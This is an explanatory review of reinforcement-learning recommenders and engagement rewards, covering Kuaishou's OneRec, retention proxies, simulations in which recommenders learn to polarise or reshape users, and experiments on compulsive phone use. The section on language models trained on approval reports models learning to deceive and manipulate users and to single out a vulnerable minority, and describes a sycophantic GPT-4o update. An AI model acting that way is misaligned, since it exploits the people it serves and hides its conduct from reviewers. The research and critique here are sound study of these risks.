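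The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the team's next version, which uses real user behaviour to avoid errors in the learned reward. The system compares how long someone plays a video with how long they played others of similar length. The top quarter of videos by this measure receive a reward of +1, videos that the user explicitly dislikes receive −1, and the rest receive 0. A new update rule, GBPO, keeps every rated example in training but limits how strongly a disliked video can alter the model if the model was already unlikely to recommend it.

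Using real feedback avoids rewarding OneRec-V2 for videos that a model wrongly predicts people will watch. The team says it avoids reward hacking, but if someone watches a video to the end at two in the morning and regrets it, OneRec-V2 still records +1 unless they also press dislike. The choice of which behaviour to reward also matters. In tests on the main Kuaishou app, a learned reward raised comments by 15.5 per cent over the first OneRec, while the playing-time reward raised them by 0.9 per cent. The two rewards produced similar gains in time spent.

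The live tests covered Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. The two apps together had 400 million daily users.

| Test | Time in app (Kuaishou / Lite) | Seven-day lifetime (Kuaishou / Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec against the old system | +0.54% / +1.24% | +0.05% / +0.08% |
| OneRec-V2 against OneRec | +0.467% / +0.741% | +0.069% / +0.034% |

Each test ran the new system on 5 per cent of traffic for a week. The first result also depended on using the reward model to select among OneRec's outputs; without this step, time in the app barely changed. In a separate test, RL with the P-Score added 0.26 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.22 per cent on Lite. By the time of the 2025 reports, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on the main feeds and all requests in Kuaishou's local-services business.

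The OneRec-V2 team found that likes, comments and shares rose considerably when the new model answered every request from a small group of users, but views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7 per cent on Kuaishou and 36.7 per cent on Lite. The team called these trends concerning. It also acknowledged that its reward uses fixed rules to link short-term and long-term results, and said it wanted the model to optimise long-term value directly in future, which would give later versions the longer horizon that OneRec lacks.

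The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent system that can either recommend on its own or assist OneRec. Kuaishou tested the system for ten days on 5 per cent of traffic in part of its local-services business. The reported gains are in revenue and impressions, worth hundreds of millions of yuan a year.

### The case for retention

YouTube had found by 2012 that misleading thumbnails attract clicks. The argument for rewarding return visits is that people who feel cheated often enough will stop opening the app, so retention captures their disappointment, along with any other effects that engineers failed to anticipate. Cai, Zuo and colleagues call retention the ultimate goal of short-video recommendation and say that it reflects satisfaction.

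Netflix has an especially strong reason to care about retention, because its members pay by the month and can cancel. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that the company's experiments already aimed to improve retention and medium-term engagement. But retention is hard to use as a training reward, because one renewal a month reveals little about any particular film. A member who isn't considering cancelling will renew even after watching a dull one.

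Netflix therefore uses proxy rewards that are available sooner and are designed to agree with long-term satisfaction. thenote.app's *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, a summary of a company blog post, says that these rewards go beyond clicks and reflect what members' various actions imply about their satisfaction. It describes the recommender as a contextual bandit. Like OneRec-V2, Netflix accounts for the future through its choice of immediate reward, while Kuaishou's retention policy does so through the horizon over which it counts rewards.

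Netflix (2024) explains that a model may earn more of the proxy reward yet leave members less satisfied in the long term. The company therefore refines the proxy until a model that scores higher on it also does better in live tests. But if those tests measure retention, as they did in 2015, the refined proxy will share whatever faults retention has.

### Other reasons to come back

In a talk published by Scale Events, Netflix's Justin Basilico said that the company wants to maximise members' satisfaction and so, hopefully, their retention. Satisfaction plausibly increases retention, but using retention to measure satisfaction means inferring from people's return that they were satisfied, and this inference fails whenever something else brings them back.

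Horizon's notification system increased activity by changing which notifications people received, without changing the feed's ranking. Some of those notifications were surely welcome, but they did not improve the videos or posts people had seen the day before. If an app sends notifications and also trains its feed on retention, the feed's reward will include visits that the notifications produced. Random assignment can show whether a new feed increased visits overall, but not how satisfied the visitors were.

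People can also keep returning to a service they dislike because others use it. A parent may open Facebook every day because the school's football team announces its matches there. Leaving would mean missing the matches unless the other parents moved too, so the parent can return for years while disliking almost everything else in the feed. Retention then measures the value of the group and how hard it is to leave. Kuaishou's researchers can compare users with similar activity levels, but their system does not record why any of them came back.

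Companies can also raise retention by making it harder to leave. In an interview with Markey, Netflix's Todd Yellin said the obvious way to improve retention would be to make the cancel button harder to notice, but he distinguished short-term data from the long-term interests of the business. A recommender cannot hide a cancel button, but a company that judges its whole product by retention will reward confusing menus as well as good films.

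Retention is least reliable as a sign of satisfaction among compulsive users, who most need protection. The argument that dissatisfied users leave assumes that they can, but compulsive users by definition have trouble using an app less. Suppose 1,000 people each open an app once a day. A change to the recommender makes 30 of them quit in annoyance and leads 50 others to open the app twice a day against their own wishes. Total daily visits rise from 1,000 to 1,020, although all 80 people affected are worse off.

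In this example the number of daily users falls by 3 per cent. On Kuaishou it rose by 0.2 per cent, so the retention policy did not cause a net loss of users on that scale. This is some evidence in the policy's favour, and many of the extra visits may have been to videos that people were glad to find. But the figures are also compatible with a small group of people checking the app more than they would like.

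Neither the Horizon paper, the two Kuaishou papers from 2023 nor the two OneRec reports measured wellbeing or regret, or asked users whether they wanted to spend less time on the app. The nearest they came was the following:

| System | How far ahead the reward counts | Closest measure to users' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Not disclosed | Clicks on notifications |
| Kuaishou's retention policy | About 20 sessions | Return visits |
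| Kuaishou's constrained policy | One session | "Hate" signals, in offline tests only |
| OneRec and OneRec-V2 | One video | Likes and, in OneRec-V2's reward, dislikes |

Kuaishou could have learned much more from its 100-day experiment by asking a random sample of users in both groups whether they wanted to open the app less often. If the RL group opened the app more but was no more likely to want to cut down, that would support the company's view of retention. If the RL group was more likely to want to cut down, the policy would have succeeded as measured by its reward while moving people's use further from what they wanted.

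## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Kuaishou's figures show that its retention policy brought people back slightly more often, but not whether those people's preferences had changed. In a simulation, researchers can read users' preferences before and after the recommendations, but they also decide how those users respond to what they see. The main simulations date from 2020 to 2024, and their results depend heavily on whether the recommender gets more reward from a changed user than from an unchanged one.

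### Tampering as a causal path

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; earlier version 2021) turns the worry about manipulative recommenders into a testable definition. It begins with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The system has a record of its past recommendations and the user's clicks. It chooses a recommendation, the user's response updates the record, and a new click earns a reward.

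They show that this diagram needs another variable for the opinions and interests that the system does not record. These affect what the user clicks next, and what the user reads can change them. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

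With that variable added, a recommendation can also increase reward indirectly, by changing the user's opinion in a way that makes later clicks more likely. A system that maximises total reward can exploit this effect without an internal model of opinions. It only has to learn that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks than others.

User tampering is learnable, by their definition, if the system can affect a user's opinions and would get more reward by doing so. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. The planning system in the two-video example exploits user tampering in this sense, because it recommends V instead of A when A can't create a habit.

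Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own reward is calculated. In user tampering, the system counts every click correctly but has changed the person who clicks. Several remedies for reward tampering require that whatever is being protected has no effect on what the system observes next. Users' opinions don't meet this condition because they affect every click, and a recommender that learned nothing from clicks would be useless.

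### A recommender that polarises its users

To see whether a standard algorithm would find the longer path, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation of political recommendation. Each run consists of 30 posts shown to one user, and each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for almost as much as the first. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

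| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing a post from the opposing side makes a user more partisan. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not state the size of the factor. They based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

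The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each choice in each situation. Here a situation is the number of posts from each source that have been shown and clicked so far. The researchers chose the older form, without a neural network, because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy with enough training. A deep version might have learned a harmless policy by accident.

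With left-wing users, the trained system mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter of the run, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users were by then much more likely to click on. The system followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist, whose opinions could not change, posts that suited them. The pattern also appeared with four users who were not in its training, including an "extremely left" one with a 50 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing posts.

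An example shows why the second phase is worthwhile. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by exactly 1.1, and ignore the small discount. Thirty left-wing posts get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the chance to its 75 per cent maximum, so the remaining 23 left-wing posts get 17.25, for a total of about 18. With a multiplier below about 1.026, even one right-wing post would lose more clicks than it gained.

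The researchers also tested a simple rule that picked the first ten posts at random and then repeated whichever source had done best, and it earned similar rewards. They take this as a further reason for concern, since training settled on the polarising policy even though a cruder one did about as well. The result also suggests that an operator could give up deliberate polarisation without losing much reward. The simple rule still polarises users, because a third of its random posts come from the opposing side, but it is not designed to gain from doing so.

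### What the assumptions decide

The simulation assumes that opposing posts make people more partisan, that partisans click more, and that the effect lasts for the rest of the run. It also assumes that no users leave, so the system can spend a quarter of its time showing them posts they dislike without driving them away. If these assumptions hold and the effect is large enough, tampering increases total clicks. The experiment shows that a common algorithm can learn to tamper from clicks alone, including how to treat different users.

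Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, got a different result with different assumptions. It placed simulated users on a scale from left to right. Content close to users' views pulls those views towards it, and distant content can push them further away, which is the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans also relied on. But users who see too many posts they don't want may leave. An RL system that earned a point for each click and lost one when a user left shifted beliefs only slightly on average. It gathered users around two moderate positions, one on each side, which could be called polarisation, though fewer users ended up with extreme views.

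The difference probably comes from how much a recommender gains by changing its users. In the first simulation, a user's click rate starts at 40 per cent or less and rises to as much as 75 per cent on matching posts once the user is polarised. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends mainly on how close a post is to the user's views, so a recommender can serve people well whatever their views and gains little from changing those views.

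For a real platform, it matters whether some kinds of user produce much more engagement than others, and whether the feed can turn one kind into the other. Both are uncertain in politics. The first is obvious for habits, since someone who opens an app ten times a day earns the recommender more engagement reward than someone who opens it once. Compulsive use therefore fits the conditions of the tampering simulation better than political persuasion does, even though the simulation is about politics.

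### Learners that do not plan

A system without a long horizon may also end up exploiting changes in its users. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. In 2020, besides running the two small tests described earlier, they simulated a news site. A small neural network predicted which type of article a visitor would click on and put that type at the top of the page. Visitors became more interested in whatever they saw there. Types of visitor who liked the top article came back more often, and other types came back less often.

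The researchers trained the network with ordinary supervised learning, then added population-based training, selecting among 20 networks every 10 steps. With selection, the networks became accurate sooner, but visitors' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of visitor typically dominated the site.

Some of this extra change could be a side effect of accuracy, because a better recommender shows people their favourite topic more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks with the same accuracy. Those trained with selection still changed users more when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but changed them less when it was below. As the researchers say, the simulation guarantees some drift, so it shows that selection can increase drift.

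Their tests also showed that this behaviour can arise without selection or planning. Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time despite a discount factor of 0. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so most of its cooperative moves followed earlier cooperation, which had improved conditions. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit of those better conditions.

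The same error could occur with the two videos. Suppose that the habit fades when the system goes back to V, and that the system shows each person the same video for long stretches. Most showings of A then reach people who already have the habit. If 80 per cent of A's showings and 20 per cent of V's reach such people, A averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6 minutes and V averages 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. A myopic system that cannot observe the habit will choose A, although people with the habit watch both videos for equally long and people without it watch V for longer.

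A model described as "supervised" may therefore have been trained on data from people whom its earlier recommendations had already changed. An auditor would need to know whether it was, and how the company chose between versions of the model.

### Predicting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate whether a new recommender might change its users before a company releases it. Their method uses ordinary logs, which record the lists people saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences.

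The researchers train a neural network to estimate, from a person's history, the probability of each preference the person might currently have. A fixed formula, the choice model, combines these probabilities with the next list of recommendations to predict which item the person will choose. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the logs. To test a new policy, the researchers let it produce a list, draw a simulated choice from the predictions, add that choice to the history and repeat. After many repetitions with many users, they can see how preferences would change under that policy.

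To decide which preference changes are bad, Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, rather than defining good preferences. One is no change. The other, which they call a natural preference shift, is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. They then ask how much a person would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had followed a safe shift. If that value is much lower than the value the person actually put on those items, the policy needs a closer look. The same comparison can serve as a penalty in training, by adding both safe-shift values to the ordinary engagement reward.

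Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users value an item more the closer it lies to their own direction. They all start near 130 degrees, but users at about 80 or 270 degrees choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect future items to satisfy. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this setup so that an RL system could gain from shifting preferences.

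The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. These policies trained directly on the simulated users.

| Judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
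| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one by moving users' preferences away from where they started and concentrating them in one small region. The items users ended up choosing had no value according to their original preferences. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

These figures illustrate a question that Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) asked about recommenders in general in *Understanding or Manipulation*. Clicks and browsing time can rise because a system understands its users better, or because it has become better at exploiting human weaknesses to make people consume too much, as the abstract of the version published in 2024 explains. A test that records only engagement provides just the first row of the table, where the long-horizon policy wins. The other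 rows distinguish between the two explanations, but they require an estimate of what people would otherwise have wanted.

The penalty kept users much closer to their original preferences. Engagement was 5.28, which is 30 per cent below the unpenalised long-horizon policy and 8 per cent below the unpenalised myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company like Kuaishou, whose engineers treat a 0.01 per cent change in retention as significant, probably would not. The penalised policy's high sum is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the policy was trained to maximise that sum.

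A real company would have to rely on the learned model of its users, both to train the policy and to judge it. When Carroll and colleagues tried this, the model estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-horizon policy, more than twice the true 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised policy, close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the policies correctly, but its error was largest for the unpenalised policy, which an engineer would most need to detect. This may be because training had steered that policy towards situations where the model's estimates were too high.

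### Is a random feed natural?

Preferences also change for good reasons, so a baseline that allows some drift is better than one that treats every new interest as damage. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences people would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely. In practice they use random recommendations, since a random system at least isn't optimized to influence users.

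The substitute works badly in the two-video example. A random feed shows A on half of all visits, so each visit has a 10 per cent chance of creating the habit. After ten visits, 65 per cent of users have it, compared with 89 per cent if the system always shows A. If the habit is a compulsion, most of the harm would count as natural under this baseline.

A random feed also reflects whatever people upload. If publishers have learned to write angry headlines, as they did on Facebook, many of the random items will be angry. Few people would keep using a random feed. In Sparr's simulation, random recommendations drew clicks only 17 per cent of the time, and every user had left after about 80 of them. Estimating someone's preferences after a year of random videos therefore assumes they kept using an app they would probably have closed in the first week.

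The baseline can also be wrong in the other direction. Someone learning chess benefits from watching videos in a sensible order, which random recommendations would almost never produce. Penalising departures from the random baseline would discourage the recommender from teaching them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies.

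No baseline of this kind uses the person's own view of the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues, as its title indicates, that a solution requires knowing people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to become more interested in chess and less interested in celebrity feuds, even while clicking on the feuds. Asking them would distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones better than comparison with any random feed, although a year of recommendations might have influenced their answer too.

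### Removing the incentive to interfere

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid judging preferences at all. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. Their path-specific objective, which Ward and colleagues also favour, rewards actions as though they had no effect on the delicate part.

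They illustrate it with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates the value of the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes in the world even though it gains nothing from causing them.

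Farquhar and colleagues then reran the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate. They scored each network in the contest by how well it would have done if interests had followed a separate course. They tried three such courses: interests frozen at the start, growing by a fixed rule, or developing as they would under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

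The drift still continued because readers in this simulation become more interested in anything they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore protects people only if the side effects of a recommender with no incentive to change users are harmless, which the researchers call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing pressures, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

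The same experiment explains why an earlier remedy, context swapping, failed. Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the simulated world at every step, so that it could not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their small tests but not on the news site. In the rerun, swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' interests. Later it made the networks more accurate, and interests drifted further than before.

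The choice of what to call delicate matters especially for compulsive use. Farquhar and colleagues did not protect readers' loyalty, meaning how often readers came back, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty with a good service. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as they intended. If the method were applied in this form to a retention policy like Kuaishou's, the policy would still have an incentive to form habits. Protecting return visits too would remove that incentive, but it would also remove most of the reward for a good service.

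A platform would also struggle to calculate the objective. It would need to know how a person would respond to this year's recommendations if they still had last year's interests, even though the recommendations had changed those interests. No experiment can observe the same person both with and without that change. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, such effects can only be estimated with further assumptions, which a simulation can supply. In practice, the method would depend on a user model like the one Carroll and colleagues trained.

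Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the work differently, among several models that represent the interests of, for example, users, content creators and society. The model that represents users would not plan ahead, while the others could. This would remove long-term learning where tampering could arise, but nobody has yet shown that the combined system would avoid tampering.

### When the operator wants to steer people

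Sparr's thesis was mainly about operators who set out to change opinions, whereas any manipulation described so far was an unintended result of pursuing engagement. He rewarded one RL system only for clicks on the most extreme content, and a second only for clicks on moderate content. To earn more reward, each had to move its simulated users towards the content it was rewarded for. The first moved most of the population towards the two extremes, and the second moved it towards the middle.

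Steering cost less than one might expect:

| System | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| RL, points for any click | 60% | 15% |
| RL, points for extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| RL, points for moderate content | 51% | 23% |

Sparr considers the loss of clicks and users a strong argument against deploying such a system. It may be for a company with purely commercial aims, but the polarising system lost only one percentage point of clicks, and an owner or government with political aims might gladly accept that loss. The result depends on invented users, and Sparr says he did not mean to prove that this is happening or that it is possible with current methods.

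His simulation varied political leaning and did not include false claims, but an operator who wanted to spread disinformation could set the reward in the same way, by counting engagement with a chosen story. The operator could also promote the story by raising its score in a supervised ranker. RL could additionally show each person a different sequence of items, which would make the campaign harder to notice.

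### Language models trained on approval

A closely related problem can arise when a company trains a chatbot's language model by RL on user feedback, for instance by rewarding answers that get a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models this way with simulated users in practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

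A made-up example shows how such a small group can affect training. Suppose that everyone gives an honest answer a score of 0.7, while a manipulative answer gets 1 from vulnerable users and 0.2 from the rest. Manipulating everyone averages about 0.22, far below the 0.7 for honesty. Manipulating only the vulnerable 2 per cent and answering everyone else honestly averages 0.706, slightly above it. Training can therefore favour a policy that looks honest in almost every conversation. A reviewer who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

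The polarising recommender also learned whom to influence and left the centrist alone. But a chatbot can get a better rating by influencing only the judgement that the person makes at the end of the conversation, without changing their lasting preferences. Ward and colleagues similarly argue that even a single interaction creates an incentive to manipulate. A chatbot can also write whatever might persuade a particular person, whereas a recommender has to choose from existing items.

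Williams and Carroll discuss two possible remedies: further safety training, and a second language model that filters out bad answers during training. Such a filter removes only the manipulation it detects, so training can still reward the rest.

A deployed product had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Its tests with users had looked favourable before the release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

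This is good evidence that approval can be a misspecified reward in a real product, and that comparing ratings can miss the fault. It is much weaker evidence for tampering, because the model may have been satisfying an existing taste for flattery. OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to make users more susceptible to get better ratings later, or that it had singled out a vulnerable minority.

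### Has a deployed recommender tampered with its users?

No published study has shown that a deployed recommender changes its users' preferences to increase engagement. Evidence from recommenders in 2025 and 2026 addresses only related questions. The reward hacking at Kuaishou exploited a flawed prediction of viewing, and the shift in opinions on X does not show that the ranking learned to cause it.

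*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives several reasons why it is hard to establish whether deployed recommenders manipulate users. Almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people from gaming them. A company that found manipulation would have little reason to publish the evidence. Even with full access, researchers would have to show that users had changed in a harmful way, which is difficult without knowing what those users would otherwise have wanted.

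*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses public data to examine whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, estimates how much effort a user would need to change the preferences that the system acts on. The premise is that a company profits from customers who stay predictable. But the public data are a biased fraction of what Amazon's recommender receives, and a rising barrier could have other causes, such as the system giving more weight to long purchase histories because they predict sales.

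The definition by Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests a more direct test, which a company could run on its own system. Their polarising recommender could be detected in the second quarter of each run, when it kept showing posts that the user was unlikely to click on. To look for the same pattern, a company could compare a long-horizon policy with a short-horizon one trained on the same logs. It would search for groups of users to whom the long-horizon policy repeatedly shows items that are unlikely to engage them immediately, then check whether those users later become more engaged.

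Such a pattern could also have harmless causes, since recommenders show unpromising items to learn about a user, and a good introduction to a new subject may start slowly. The company could distinguish tampering from exploration by checking whether the unpromising items continue after the system has a confident estimate of the user's tastes. To distinguish tampering from teaching, the company would have to ask users whether they were glad of the change.

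## A field experiment on self-control: how much use is unwanted

Many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) ranks social media and smartphone use among the top activities for which people perceive self-control problems. But people can complain about an app and do nothing about it, so complaints alone are weak evidence of how much use is unwanted. A tougher test is to offer people a tool that cuts off their access and see whether they keep the tool. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a field experiment that did this.

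### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that checked every five seconds what was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

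The researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to use these six less. The offer was $50 for each hour that someone cut from their daily average over three weeks, or $2.50 for every hour given up. Participants learned of the offer three weeks before it began.

Separately, a random 60 per cent of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise the current day's limit. On reaching a limit, some people could postpone it immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not postpone it at all. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit.

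| Period | Reduction in the payment group, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payment | 5 |
| Three weeks with the payment | 56 |
| Next three weeks | 19 |
| Three weeks after that | 12 |

The payment cut use by 39 per cent while it lasted, so people valued a large share of this time at less than $2.50 an hour. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. In the final three weeks, 78 per cent of the people with the tool still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use.

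### Telling habit from lack of self-control

The economists define habit formation as an effect of today's use on tomorrow's demand. A self-control problem means that people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Someone can have either without the other. A person who practises the piano every evening may have a strong habit and no wish to break it, and a person who rarely eats crisps may still eat more of them than they had planned.

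The payment measures habit. A third of the reduction remained in the three weeks after the payment ended, when participants had the same phones, apps and prices as everyone else. Without a habit, they should have gone back to their old use. The limits measure self-control, because a person whose choices in the moment match their plans has no reason to want a limit. On average, participants with the tool would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

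A platform's logs contain neither comparison. As in the two-video example, someone who has looked forward to 40 minutes of YouTube all day leaves the same record as someone who meant to read a book instead. Habit is also hard to see in logs, because someone who watches a lot in both March and April may have formed a habit in March or may just like the videos. A company could measure habit by experiment, for instance by sending randomly chosen people fewer notifications for a few weeks and then returning to normal. To measure self-control, it would also have to let people make choices ahead of time.

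Participants knew about their habits but mostly didn't act on that knowledge. They predicted the lingering effect of the payment quite accurately. Someone who took this effect fully into account would have started cutting down before the payment began, because that would have made the money easier to earn. Participants did cut down early, but only by about 12 per cent as much as the researchers' model predicts for such a person. Those without the payment or the limits also underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

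### Where the 31 per cent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use of the six apps. The limits cut use by only 16 per cent, so a large part of the estimate comes from their model.

In the model, temptation makes each hour of use seem more valuable at the moment of choice than it did beforehand. Comparing the limits with the payment gives an estimate of this difference in dollars. The payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, and the limits cut it by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, so the limits had the same effect as a charge of about $1.09 an hour.

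Removing the temptation for good would also weaken the habit. According to the estimates, using the apps one minute less in one three-week period leads to 0.34 minutes less in the next, 0.22 in the one after, and so on, with each later effect about 64 per cent of the one before. The total is

1 + 0.34 + 0.22 + 0.14 + … ≈ 1.96

Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 per cent of 153.

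The second half of this estimate is less secure than the first. If weaker habits add to the effect of the limits, the effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. The researchers suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to a tool than to a price. If the second explanation is right, the true share could be closer to 16 per cent. But the estimate could also be too low. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation, though many people postponed them. Most of the alternative methods gave higher figures, as did reweighting the sample to look more like the American population. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more than before.

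People vary widely around the average. In the model, temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. In the first survey, 42 per cent said that they used their phones the right amount. A recommender could therefore create compulsive use in a minority while the typical user remains quite content.

Using the apps less had modest benefits. Both treatments reduced symptoms such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. The payment also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. People spent about half of the time saved by the limits on other phone apps.

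The experiment did not change what the apps recommended. The 31 per cent includes web browsing and messages from friends, so it does not measure the effect of recommender systems, let alone of reinforcement learning. Even so, a reward based on minutes could be badly misspecified. If the figure held for a single platform, nearly a third of the reward would come from time its users would rather have spent on something else.

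### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a platform relies on engagement to serve such users. The platform it considers aims to make people happy but can only observe how long they stay.

They model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen and, if the post appeals to it, goes straight to the next one. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based on how good the visit is likely to be, including the part that the impulsive self will control.

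Three numbers describe the content. The average value of a post to the reflective self is v, and q is the probability that this self still wants more after each post. The third, p, is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". If the time spent on one post is worth W elsewhere, the expected number of posts per visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

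and the expected net value of the visit to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the reflective self wants. The second covers the posts it sits through afterwards, which take up its time and give it no value. If the net value is negative, the user doesn't visit.

For a numerical case, let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.9. The reflective self then wants 10 posts on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The platform now makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

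| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self | Posts per visit | Net value of a visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Visits get longer and worse until the chance passes five in six, when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the starting values, provided that only moreishness changes. The content that maximises engagement then leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. In the platform's data, every change looks like an improvement until the user suddenly leaves. The researchers compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

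The platform could also have reached 14 posts per visit by improving its content. If no post hooked the impulsive self, but the reflective self wanted 14 posts instead of 10, a visit would be worth 7. The average session would be as long as in the 80 per cent row, where a visit is worth 1, so an A/B test that compared session lengths would show no difference between the two versions.

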